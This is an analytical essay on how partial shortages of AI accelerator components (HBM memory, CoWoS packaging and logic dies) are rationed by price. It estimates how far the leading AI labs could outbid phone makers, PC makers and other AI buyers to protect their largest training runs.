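# Price rationing and the largest AI training runs during partial chip shortages

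## What a partial chip shortage is, and the argument that large training runs escape it

Companies train and run large AI models on accelerators, chips specialised for large volumes of parallel arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Since 2023 buyers have wanted more accelerators than the industry can make. The limit has often been high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the processor, or advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one accelerator. When either runs short, factories make fewer accelerators, and sellers can raise prices until some buyers drop out, so supply doesn't necessarily fall by the same proportion for every buyer. Economists call this price rationing, and the buyers with the most money and the most to gain tend to drop out last.

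This leads to an argument about the pace of AI. The developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and xAI, together the leading labs) are also among the buyers with the most money to spend. If they outbid everyone else in a shortage, their largest training runs go ahead more or less as planned, and a fall in world chip output delays more capable AI by less than the size of the fall would suggest.

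### The three parts of an accelerator

The logic die is the silicon that does the arithmetic. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, produces nearly all of the dies in leading accelerators, dozens to a wafer. HBM holds the data and feeds it to the die at high speed. It consists of stacked layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones and computers, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in quantity. The last step is packaging. TSMC's version, CoWoS, places the die and the memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon full of short, dense wiring. Conventional packaging can't fit in enough connections, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress.

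More of one part can't make up for too little of another. A die without memory is useless, and so is a pile of dies and memory with no packaging line to join them. Output therefore follows the scarcest part:

accelerators = the smallest of (dies ÷ dies per chip), (HBM ÷ HBM per chip) and (packaging wafers ÷ packaging wafers per chip)

The "per chip" amounts include an allowance for waste, since a failed packaging attempt ruins the die and the memory along with it.

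Suppose, using invented numbers, that in one quarter there are enough dies for 1.5 million accelerators, enough packaging for 1.1 million and enough HBM for 1 million. Output is then 1 million. Losing a fifth of the HBM would cut output by a fifth, to 800,000. Losing a fifth of the packaging instead would cut it by 12%, to 880,000, and losing a fifth of the dies would not change it. The effect of a 20% shortage therefore depends on which part is short and how much slack it had.

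The scarcest part can also change without a factory accident. Nvidia's H100 carries 80 gigabytes of HBM, and its later B300 carries 288. As Nvidia moved its production to the B300, a given supply of HBM could support fewer accelerators. Parts outside the chip package can also limit production. In December 2026 Broadcom, which helps Google build its TPUs, named optical components and circuit boards as limits too, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity*.

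### How much of each part goes into AI chips

Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and over 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Phones, PCs and networking equipment took most of the remaining logic dies.

Epoch AI estimated these shares from indirect evidence. For demand, it took its own estimates of chip sales, adjusted them for Nvidia's and AMD's inventories, and multiplied them by the amount of each part in each type of chip. For supply, it divided TSMC's revenue from advanced wafers by an estimated price per wafer, used Micron's figure for the size of the HBM market ($35 billion in 2025), and interpolated between analysts' year-end estimates of CoWoS capacity. It then repeated the calculation many times, varying the uncertain inputs, to get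 a range. A later revision by Epoch AI still shows a large gap between logic and the other two parts, with about 90% for HBM, 87% for CoWoS and 10% for logic.

The annual figures don't show that the shortage shifted from packaging to memory during 2025. In the revised data, the four designers used 98% of CoWoS supply in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the next, then between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025 as TSMC added capacity. Their share of HBM supply rose from about two thirds through 2024 to 97% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI trusts its single-quarter numbers less than its annual ones, but the order of events fits what the suppliers were reporting at the time.

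Hardly anyone outside AI has a use for CoWoS or HBM, so AI firms would take most of both even in a glut, and their high share doesn't prove scarcity on its own. The evidence of scarcity is that suppliers had sold out. The share indicates how many other customers AI firms could outbid for the same part. There were many such customers for logic dies and few for HBM or packaging.

The 12% figure does not describe current conditions. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counted logic wafers among the tightest constraints by May 2026. TSMC's lines for 3-nanometre chips, the process used for the newest accelerators, had gone from about 70% utilisation in early 2025 to roughly full by the end of that year. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reported that advanced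 logic and CoWoS were both still in short supply in July.

A stoppage at a memory plant would take at least two months to affect accelerator shipments, and perhaps another three to affect working data centres. In Epoch AI's original estimate, TSMC fabricates the logic die about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships, and packaging, which requires the HBM, happens about 8 weeks before. (The revision uses 10 weeks for dies because it counts from the finished wafer.) Chip designers also keep stocks, so a stoppage of a few weeks might never affect customers. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory across all its products in January 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that a good part of the raw materials in it was HBM.

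### Partial shocks, total losses and surging demand

A partial supply shock temporarily removes some, but not most, of the planned output of a needed part. A fire at one memory plant would probably count, as would a process that yields fewer working chips than planned. Nvidia had a similar yield problem in 2024 with the new form of CoWoS packaging that its Blackwell chips needed. A mask change fixed the problem by late in the year. Blackwell shipments ran late, and the older H200 filled the gap, as Epoch AI describes.

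If most of the world's chip production were lost, bidding couldn't do much to help the leading labs, because it only moves chips from one buyer to another. Nearly all leading AI chips pass through TSMC, mainly in Taiwan, so a war or blockade there could remove almost the entire supply at once. Let *s* be the share of a year's new chips that the labs had planned to take, leaving 1 − *s* for everyone else. Even if the labs outbid every other buyer, they can get all the chips they planned for only if the missing fraction is no bigger than 1 − *s*.

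With 20% of chips missing, the condition holds as long as other buyers would have received at least a fifth of all chips. They probably would have, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the five leading labs together used less than half the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The labs' share of *new* chips may well be higher, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry. With 80% missing, the condition fails for any plausible value of that share.

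The shortage of 2025 and 2026 arose because demand outgrew supply, not because of a supply shock in this sense. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and some memory prices still rose several-fold. *TSMC says AI demand is straining entire supply chain, not just chipmakers* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in June 2026 that the whole supply chain was struggling to keep up. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) traces memory shortages across several industries to AI demand for HBM.

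I don't think evidence from this episode applies directly to a real fall in supply, even though prices rise in both cases.

 

When demand surges, the buyers who push prices up have new money to spend. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April 2026, according to CNAS. A fall in supply doesn't increase anyone's budget, so a lab that pays more per chip has to raise the money, cut other spending or buy fewer chips. But suppliers are already selling everything they can make, so prices would probably react quickly if a shock hit now.

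### What labs do with their chips, and how many already exist

A leading lab uses its chips for final training runs, other research, and inference. Final training runs produce the models it releases. Other research covers the experiments before those runs and the generation of synthetic training data. Inference means running a trained model, for customers or for the lab's own staff.

Research and development accounts for most of AI companies' spending on computing power, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for governments by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Final training runs make up a minority of that research spending, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A lab that loses some chips could therefore cut other work before its largest run.

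It also has the chips it bought in earlier years. The stock of compute is all the chips in operation, and the flow is the new chips that arrive in a given period. Analysts usually count both in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The stock had roughly tripled in a year.

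A shortage reduces shipments of new chips but doesn't remove the chips already in use. In a simple case, shipments of new accelerators, measured in H100-equivalents, run 20% below plan for one year and then return to plan without making up the missing chips. If this had happened in 2025, about 2.7 million of some 13 million new H100-equivalents would not have shipped. That is more than OpenAI's entire computing power at the end of that year, which Epoch AI puts at around 1.7 million. The cumulative total would have been 13% lower, at about 17.3 million instead of 20 million, because it includes chips from earlier years.

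Most of those older chips are still good enough to train frontier models. The median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model that a developer trained on it is 3.9 years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Few chips are that old, because the stock triples every year. But the older chips are already in use, so a lab that moves them to a training run has to take them away from customers or experiments.

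### The argument, step by step

Applied to that year of missing chips, the argument runs as follows.

1. Scarcity raises the price of accelerators, and of computing time on them.
2. The leading labs can pay the higher price, and they will, because computing power is worth more to them than to most other buyers.
3. They therefore keep most of the chips they had planned on, and other buyers absorb most of the loss.
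4. Where some of the loss does reach a leading lab, the lab protects its largest training runs and cuts elsewhere.
5. So the largest runs lose less computing power than the market as a whole, and AI timelines slip by less than the fall in total output suggests.

CNAS comes close to stating premises 1 and 2. Its analysts expect scarcity to keep computing prices high, and write that well-funded AI companies "can likely absorb the premium" while academics and other researchers risk losing access. They were arguing for public subsidies to researchers, not forecasting what would happen to training runs. They also show that ability to pay isn't always enough, because long-term contracts tie up so much of the capacity for memory and logic that latecomers can't get more at any price. Even a rich lab's access could therefore depend on whether its suppliers signed early.

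The best-known support for premise 3 is in the International AI Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that shortages sometimes delay important chip components, but argue that major AI companies can sustain their growth in the near term by "capturing large fractions of the AI chip stock". They cite an estimate that a single company owns between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips at any one time.

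This supports the premise less than it first seems to. The estimate covers who owns chips, but OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs from cloud companies, so a large share for Google or Amazon isn't necessarily a large share for either lab. The passage is also about continuing to grow while production expands, which is easier than keeping to a plan when production falls short of it. Bengio and colleagues' wider conclusion is that chip production won't stop the largest models from scaling before 2030, provided that investment continues.

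Premise 4 depends on decisions inside a company rather than on the market. CNAS lists the choices facing a lab short of computing power: tighter limits on customers, higher prices, less research, smaller models or a worse product. Because a lab could choose to train a smaller model, its wealth doesn't guarantee that it will protect its largest run.

The step to premise 5 is probably the weakest, because it assumes that progress depends mainly on the size of the largest runs. If progress depends just as much on the experiments that come before them, a lab could finish its flagship run on schedule and still be late with the next model, because it had left too little compute for the research that model needed.

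The conclusion that the largest runs lose less than the fall in output suggests could also easily hold without price rationing. If output falls 20%, the existing stock of chips limits the loss of compute to about 13% before any buyer outbids another. Price rationing adds protection only if the largest runs lose less than that.

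## How scarce memory is taken from phones and computers, and why packaging differs

The three companies that make HBM also make the ordinary DRAM in phones, PCs and servers, using much of the same factory equipment. When they can't make enough of both, they have to decide whose orders to cut. Since late 2025, AI companies have mostly got their memory, while phone and PC makers have paid several times the old price for it and sold fewer devices. In a packaging shortage, AI companies could take little capacity from other buyers, because hardly anyone outside AI uses the packaging lines.

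### Why AI buyers give way last

Suppose a part makes up a share *h* of what a product costs, and the price of the part rises by a fraction *p*. The cost of the product then rises by *h* × *p*. If the seller passes all of that on, sales fall by roughly

*e* × *h* × *p*

where *e* is the percentage of sales lost for every 1% added to the price. This works well for small increases and badly for large ones. A product keeps its buyers through a shortage if the scarce part is a small share of the bill, or if buyers value the product so highly that they hardly react to its price.

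In late 2025 memory made up 15% to 20% of the parts cost of a mid-range phone and 10% to 15% for a flagship, according to *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) by the market research firm IDC. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that memory costs rose by about 350% over the following year. With *p* at 3.5, the mid-range phone's parts bill rises by 52% to 70%. If memory started at 17.5% of the bill, it ends up at 49%, so a further rise in memory prices adds nearly three times as much to the bill, in percentage terms, as the same rise would have at the start.

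Nvidia's B200 accelerator has 192 gigabytes of HBM, which Epoch AI estimates costs $14 to $17 a gigabyte, or about $2,900 per chip. The Business Engineer, a newsletter that repeats Epoch AI's estimate, puts the full manufacturing cost at about $6,400 and the selling price at $30,000 to $40,000. HBM makes up 7% to 10% of the selling price. If the price of HBM also rose by 350%, the B200 would cost 25% to 34% more.

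HBM prices have risen far less than that so far, because sellers set them once a year. In January 2026 analysts expected HBM prices to rise by 1% to 22% over the year and ordinary DRAM prices by 54% to 116% (Jishnu and Ansari, *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*, 2026). The next contracts will cost more. TrendForce, a Taiwanese firm that surveys chip prices, expects HBM4 to sell for $3 to $5.50 a gigabit in 2027, or $24 to $44 a gigabyte (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026). On a chip with as much memory as the B200, the increase would add between 4% and 19% to the selling price.

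All of this depends on measuring memory's share against the price the buyer pays. Memory makes up a far larger share of manufacturing cost for an accelerator than for a phone. Epoch AI estimates that HBM made up 63% of what the main AI chip designers spent on components at the end of 2025. Memory's share of the buyer's price is a tenth or less because Nvidia sells the chip for about five or six times what it costs to make. Nvidia could also absorb a large increase in memory prices, whereas a company selling $100 phones on thin margins couldn't.

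Besides accelerators, a data centre needs large amounts of ordinary server DRAM and of NAND flash, the memory used for storage. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash together take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and will take 68% in 2027. Total spending rises by half between the two years, so for every $100 these companies spend in 2026, they would spend $150 in 2027. Spending on memory would rise from $47 to $102, while spending on everything else would fall from $53 to $48.

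If that forecast is roughly right, memory is a large part of the bill for AI companies as well, so a low *h* can't be the main reason they keep buying. The main reason is that *e* is low. Computing power is worth so much to them that they hardly react to its price, and they have had the money to keep buying. In October 2025 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta told Micron that they would take as much memory as it could deliver, whatever the price, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for *The AI frenzy is driving a new global supply chain crisis*. But the forecast also implies a limit, because buyers who won't cut back on memory may have less money for processors, buildings and power.

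Phone makers can also respond by putting less memory in each device, which accelerator designers mostly can't do. Counterpoint, another research firm, found phone makers doing this and dropping low-margin models in 2026, according to IANS's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026). Memory per accelerator, meanwhile, is rising. Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, will carry 384 gigabytes of HBM per GPU, a third more than the B300.

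### Moving wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM

Each silicon wafer that DRAM makers use for HBM is one they can't use for phone or PC memory. TrendForce estimates in *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) that HBM took about 18% of the three big makers' DRAM wafers at the end of 2025. It expects that share to be 22% at the end of 2026 and 30% at the end of 2027.

Now suppose an accident removes a fraction *d* of all DRAM wafers, and the makers protect HBM completely. If HBM's share of wafers is *w*, everyone else loses

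*d* ÷ (1 − *w*)

If memory makers lose 10% of their wafers but fully protect HBM, which uses 22% of the normal total, the supply of wafers for other users falls by about 13%. At the 30% HBM share expected for 2027, it would fall by 14%. Accelerator production would not fall in either case. With HBM at 22%, makers could in principle continue protecting it until they had lost 78% of all wafers.

That overstates the cushion, since AI servers need ordinary DRAM too. Data centres of all kinds will take about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. If memory makers protected every data centre from a 10% loss of output, phones, PCs, cars and other products would lose a third of their supply. With a 20% loss, they would lose two thirds. Those are extreme cases, because some data-centre servers don't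 do AI work, and some of their owners would stop buying as prices rose. But the cushion is probably closer to 30% of memory output than to 78%.

A loss of HBM alone is easier to cover, at least in theory. If HBM output fell 20% short, accelerator shipments would also fall 20% below plan, assuming HBM is the scarcest part. HBM uses 22% of DRAM wafers, so memory makers would need another 4.4% of all DRAM wafers to replace the lost output. Taking them from ordinary DRAM would reduce its supply by 5.6%.

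The calculation comes out almost the same in bits of memory. Micron's chief business officer, Sumit Sadana, says that each extra bit of HBM displaces three bits of ordinary DRAM (Chan, 2026, *AI's Brutal Trade-off*). HBM makes up about 9% of DRAM bits in 2026, so a fifth of it is 1.8% of all bits. Replacing that much would displace 5.4% of all bits, or 5.9% of ordinary DRAM. TrendForce's figures imply a similar ratio. If 22% of the wafers yield 9% of the bits, an ordinary wafer holds about 2.9 times as many bits as an HBM wafer. TrendForce (2025) also reported a ratio of four to one, which would raise the share of ordinary DRAM displaced to about 8%.

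HBM uses so many wafers partly because its dies are larger and partly because more of them fail. In 2024 only 50% to 60% of the HBM that makers started to produce ended up working, and the dies took up 60% more area than ordinary DRAM, according to I-Connect007's *HBM3e Production Surge Expected to Make Up 35% of Advanced Process Wafer*. Dividing the relative area, 1.6, by the middle of the yield range, 0.55, gives 2.9 again, if we ignore the smaller losses in ordinary DRAM.

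But extra wafers don't help unless memory makers can turn them into HBM. They have to run vertical wires through each die, bond the dies into a stack and test it, and ordinary phone memory skips these steps. TrendForce's 2024 estimate of HBM output started from each company's stacking capacity. If a fire, a faulty machine or a bad batch of bonding material stopped a stacking line, SK Hynix could take every wafer planned for phones and still not make more HBM. Phone makers might benefit for a while, because wafers meant for HBM could go into ordinary DRAM.

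Memory makers have had trouble moving capacity even between products that are more alike. At the end of 2026 they were trying to make more server memory and less phone memory, but component shortages, limited packaging and test capacity, and inflexible wafer lines kept them from meeting demand, according to 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*. They had been shifting capacity for more than a year by then, whereas after a sudden accident they would have only weeks.

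It also isn't certain that the makers would want to protect HBM. If a bit of HBM uses three times as much wafer as a bit of server DRAM, it needs to sell for about three times the price to earn the same per wafer, before the extra cost of stacking. HBM3e, the generation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, used to sell for four or five times as much as server DRAM. I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* reports that TrendForce expected the gap to shrink to between one and two times by the end of 2026. TrendForce calculates that a wafer of server DRAM began to earn more than a wafer of HBM in the first quarter of 2026, and it expects the makers to divide their wafers according to what HBM buyers agree to pay for 2027.

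For most of 2026, price alone would have moved wafers away from accelerators, because the HBM price was set annually and couldn't change with the market. A shock in the middle of a contract year would have widened the gap between HBM and market prices unless buyers agreed to reopen the contract price. Phone makers wouldn't have gained much, because the wafers would have gone to server memory, whose biggest buyers are the same cloud companies that buy accelerators.

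### Who went short in 2025 and 2026

DRAM suppliers held an average of 13 to 17 weeks of inventory in late 2024 but only two to four weeks in October 2025, according to Reuters. Prices then rose faster than almost anyone had forecast. TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) puts the industry's DRAM revenue at $53.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026), citing TrendForce's data, reports that quarterly revenue had passed $192.6 billion by the third quarter of 2026. DRAM production cannot grow 3.6-fold in nine months, so nearly all of the increase came from higher prices.

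Memory prices have risen more slowly since the middle of 2026. Average DRAM prices rose 47% in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026). Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that TrendForce forecast a 10% to 15% rise in contract prices for ordinary DRAM in the fourth quarter. TrendForce expects smaller rises in 2027, which compound to between 8% and 31% over the year, and no fall in any quarter.

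Retail prices rose too. In *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*, Burke, Williams and Thang (2026) compared listings from September 2026 with those from a year earlier and found that a 32-gigabyte kit of DDR5, the current type of PC memory, cost 363% more on average. Microsoft raised Xbox console prices by $100 to $150, and Apple raised prices across most of its computers and tablets.

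Phone shipments fell 22% year over year in the third quarter of 2026, the largest fall IDC has recorded. In August, IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026) forecast a 16.7% fall for the full year. By December, IDC had reduced the forecast fall to 14.0%, followed by 12.6% in 2027, according to TechSpot. IDC expects PC shipments to fall 13.9% in 2026 and 11.2% in 2027. Counterpoint forecasts almost the same fall in phone shipments for 2026 but only 6% for 2027. These forecasts deserve some suspicion, because a year earlier IDC's pessimistic scenario for 2026 was a 5.2% fall in phone shipments.

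Shipments of the cheapest phones are falling fastest. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to drop by roughly 350 million, from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. It expects the whole market to shrink by about 310 million over the same period, so shipments of phones above $200 would grow slightly. Some of those will be the same models at a higher price, since IDC expects the average phone to cost $682 in 2027, according to Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*.

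This fits the derivation, although the cost shares explain only part of it. IDC's August forecast had Android phones down 24.3% for the year and iPhones down 1.3%. The difference between memory shares of 15–20% and 10–15% of the parts cost is far too small to explain that gap. Apple also has richer customers and larger margins, and it secures its memory one to two years ahead. Estimating *e* from the August numbers would be misleading. Shipments fell 16.7% while the average price rose 27.6%, which suggests a value of about 0.6, but the average rose partly because cheap phones made up a smaller share of sales.

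The shortage also hurt other industries. In June 2026 trade associations for American carmakers, telecoms companies, medical device makers and retailers asked the US government to step in, according to CSIS. Some phone makers can also buy from ChangXin Memory Technologies, a Chinese DRAM maker with about 10% of the market by revenue, which has probably eased the shortage for Chinese brands. TrendForce's wafer shares don't include ChangXin's output.

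In 2025, SK Hynix told analysts that it expected the shortage to last until late 2027. IDC now expects some relief in the second half of 2028, when new factories open, but thinks AI and server customers will get much of the new capacity first. Building a memory plant takes at least two years, and the makers have not rushed to expand. IDC's *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026) argues that they are deliberately limiting output after losing money in earlier gluts.

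This shortage came from demand, and DRAM supply was expected to keep growing throughout it. At the end of 2025, IDC forecast that supply would grow 16% in 2026, which is slower than usual. The episode can therefore show which buyers cut back when memory gets expensive, but not what would happen if supply suddenly fell.

Device makers had time to prepare: Lenovo built up stocks of memory, and Apple and others had long-standing supply deals. A plant fire would come without warning, when suppliers have weeks of inventory instead of months. Replacing a fifth of HBM would take 6% to 8% of supply from ordinary DRAM users, a smaller share than phone and PC makers have already lost in unit sales. But the people still buying phones are the ones who minded the price rises least, so freeing up the next few per cent would probably take a larger price rise than the last few did.

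### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

A supply-side shock hit the chip industry in 2026. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February, most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz stopped, which blocked about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas and around a third of its helium. Taiwan and South Korea, which together make most of the world's AI chips and much of its memory, generate 30% to 40% of their electricity from gas. In April, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) concluded that a long closure probably wouldn't interrupt chip production.

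Epoch AI applied the cost-share argument to energy, one step further up the supply chain. TSMC used about 8% of Taiwan's electricity in 2024, at a cost of around $3 billion, less than 3% of its revenue. Gas prices in Asia had risen by about 70%. If electricity prices rose as much, the added cost (*h* × *p*) would be 2% of revenue, for a company with an operating margin above 50%. Epoch AI thought power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten the factories.

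Helium was the more worrying input because chipmakers use it to cool wafers and, according to one source, take 24% of world supply. By the wafer formula, with a third of the supply gone and chipmakers keeping all of theirs, other users, including hospitals with MRI machines and makers of fibre-optic cable, would lose about 43% of theirs. Several experts told the *New York Times* that chipmakers could outbid these users, though they expected helium to be difficult to ship. South Korea claimed its reserves would last until June.

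Epoch AI wrote during a shaky ceasefire and described its conclusions as tentative. Chip output since then is harder to determine, but there is no sign of a large loss. DRAM revenue kept rising through the third quarter, though mostly because prices rose. The number of bits shipped is better evidence. In its December outlook, TrendForce expected memory makers to ship more bits in the fourth quarter as they added capacity, according to Yicai. A loss of one or two per cent could easily go unnoticed amid that growth, but a loss of 20% could not.

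The war affected phone makers more directly. Higher oil and transport prices added to their costs when they were already under pressure from the memory shortage, according to an IDC forecast reported by TelcoNews.

The Hormuz shock is therefore a poor test of what happens when AI chips themselves are scarce, because it doesn't seem to have reached the supply of those chips. It does suggest that chipmakers are hard to hurt through shortages of cheap inputs that they share with many other industries. That protection also depends on governments not intervening in the market. Epoch AI noted that Taiwan or South Korea could ration electricity in a severe crisis to keep homes supplied, and TSMC couldn't get power by offering to pay more if its factories were cut off. But it expected both governments to prioritize chip factories over other industrial users.

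### Packaging, where nearly every customer is an AI company

CoWoS packaging is also a small part of an accelerator's price. Epoch AI estimates that it made up about 15% of component spending on AI chips at the end of 2025. For a chip like the B200, whose manufacturing cost is roughly a fifth of its price, that comes to around 3% of the price. If TSMC doubled its packaging charge and the buyer bore the full increase, the chip would cost only about 3% more.

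So AI companies would certainly pay more for packaging in a shortage. The trouble is that they would be bidding mainly against each other. Let *a* be the share of CoWoS that AI chip designers already use, and let a fraction *d* of capacity disappear. Even if they take over every other customer's slots, they can't get more than the 1 − *d* that remains. Their smallest possible loss is

1 − (1 − *d*) ÷ *a*

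or nothing, if that comes out negative. With *a* at 90%, roughly Epoch AI's original estimate for 2025, a 20% loss would cost them at least 11%. The revised 87% brings that down to 8%. With *a* at 100%, they would lose the full 20%.

The same formula applies to HBM stacking lines if AI designers' share of those lines matches their share of HBM by value. Each row of the table assumes that a fifth of the output is lost.

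| What loses a fifth of its output | Share used for AI chips | Smallest possible loss to AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM wafers, end of 2026 | 22% | none |
| HBM stacking, 2025 average | about 90% | 11% |
| HBM stacking, end of 2025 | 97% | 18% |
| CoWoS, 2025 average | 87% | 8% |
| CoWoS, early 2025 | 99% | 19% |

Shortages tend to happen when AI designers are already using nearly all the supply, so the 18% and 19% rows are a better guide than the averages. Even those figures hold only if TSMC and the memory makers drop all their other customers. Epoch AI's estimate covers only four designers, so the remaining CoWoS users probably include other companies that make AI chips, such as Microsoft and Meta. Giving their slots to Nvidia would maintain its output but reduce theirs.

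Packaging problems can also waste memory, because the HBM in a failed package is lost. Epoch AI assumes that between 65% and 95% of Nvidia's Blackwell packages pass their final test. If the pass rate fell from 90% to 72%, TSMC would ship a fifth fewer accelerators from the same number of dies and memory stacks. Making up the shortfall would take 25% more HBM when no spare supply is available.

The example shortfall, with new chip shipments 20% below plan for a year, is therefore much more likely to start in packaging or HBM stacking than in the supply of DRAM wafers. A wafer shortage would have to be very large, or come too suddenly for memory makers to react, to cut accelerator shipments by a fifth. In a packaging or stacking shortage, phone and PC buyers can absorb almost none of the loss because they weren't using the missing capacity, so AI companies have to divide the loss among themselves.

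## How leading labs outbid other AI buyers, and how far they can go

In a packaging or stacking shortage, a leading lab can get the chips it planned on only by taking them from other AI buyers. The number it can take depends on how many chips those buyers were going to get and whether they'd give them up at a price the lab can pay.

### Who uses the world's AI chips

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the AI computing power in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab probably used about 15% between them. The five leading labs, these four and xAI, probably used less than half in total. These figures count the chips each lab uses, whether it owns or rents them.

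The figure for OpenAI is the best supported. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres' power capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this capacity into H100-equivalents, assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling and allowing some time for installation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also describes a second method, which divides OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion by typical rental prices. The two methods give 1.74 million and 1.64 million H100-equivalents, respectively.

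The evidence on Anthropic is weaker because it comes mainly from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. For the labs inside Google and Meta, Epoch AI had to guess how much of the parent company's computing power each one gets.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives revised estimates for all five labs. The last column divides each median by 16 million H100-equivalents, the total running if chips take one quarter to install.

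| Lab | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta's AI lab | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of the total. If installation takes two quarters, the total is smaller and the medians come to about half of it, or a little less because the longer delay also reduces the estimates for Google and Meta. Uncertainty about the world total therefore matters about as much as uncertainty about the labs.

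Epoch AI gives only a partial breakdown of the rest. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI computing power and use roughly half of it for work other than frontier AI, such as serving Google's cloud customers or choosing which posts and advertisements people see. Some of the remainder goes to smaller developers of language models and to companies that run open-weight models, which anyone can download. Some also goes to AI systems for images, audio, biology and robotics.

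Some of these users would be hard to outbid. Meta's recommendation systems support an advertising business that brings in more than $200 billion a year, so Meta has good reason to keep chips for them even at much higher prices. A startup renting a few hundred GPUs would be much easier to outbid.

### How many chips the labs could take from others

A lab that is growing faster than the industry takes a larger share of *new* chips than it holds of the stock. Suppose a group of labs holds a share *k* of the world's stock and plans to multiply its computing power by *G* over the year, while the world's stock multiplies by *W*. The group's planned share of new chips is

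*s* = *k* × (*G* − 1) ÷ (*W* − 1)

Now let the supply of new chips fall short of plan by a fraction *x*. Only 1 − *x* of the planned chips exist. If the group still takes *s*, its share of what is left has to rise to

*s* ÷ (1 − *x*)

Everyone else had planned on 1 − *s* and has to absorb the whole shortfall, so they lose a fraction

*x* ÷ (1 − *s*)

of their new chips. Full protection ends, as before, once *x* is larger than 1 − *s*. Even if the group then took every chip, it would lose 1 − (1 − *x*) ÷ *s* of what it had planned.

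With new shipments 20% below plan, the numbers are:

| Group's planned share of new chips | Share it needs in the shortage | Loss to everyone else | Largest shortfall the group could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 25% | 80% |
| 45% | 56% | 36% | 55% |
| 80% | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The 20% row is close to the combined position of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the two labs together added about 2.3 million H100-equivalents that year. If the world's working stock tripled to 16 million, they took about 22% of the additions.

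The 45% row reasonably approximates all five labs combined. They would take 38% of new chips if they grew at the same rate as everyone else, and 48% if they grew 3.5-fold while the world's stock tripled. In the 80% row, the group can only just protect itself from the shortage, and nobody else gets any new chips.

Suppose the world has 1 unit of AI chips at the start of the year in which shipments run 20% below plan, and that this stock was due to triple. That would require 2.0 units of new chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 0.2 units and plan to quadruple to 0.8, so they need 0.6 units, or 30% of the planned supply. When only 1.6 units arrive, the two labs need 37.5% of them to stay on plan. If they get that share, everyone else gets 1.0 units instead of 1.4, or 29% less.

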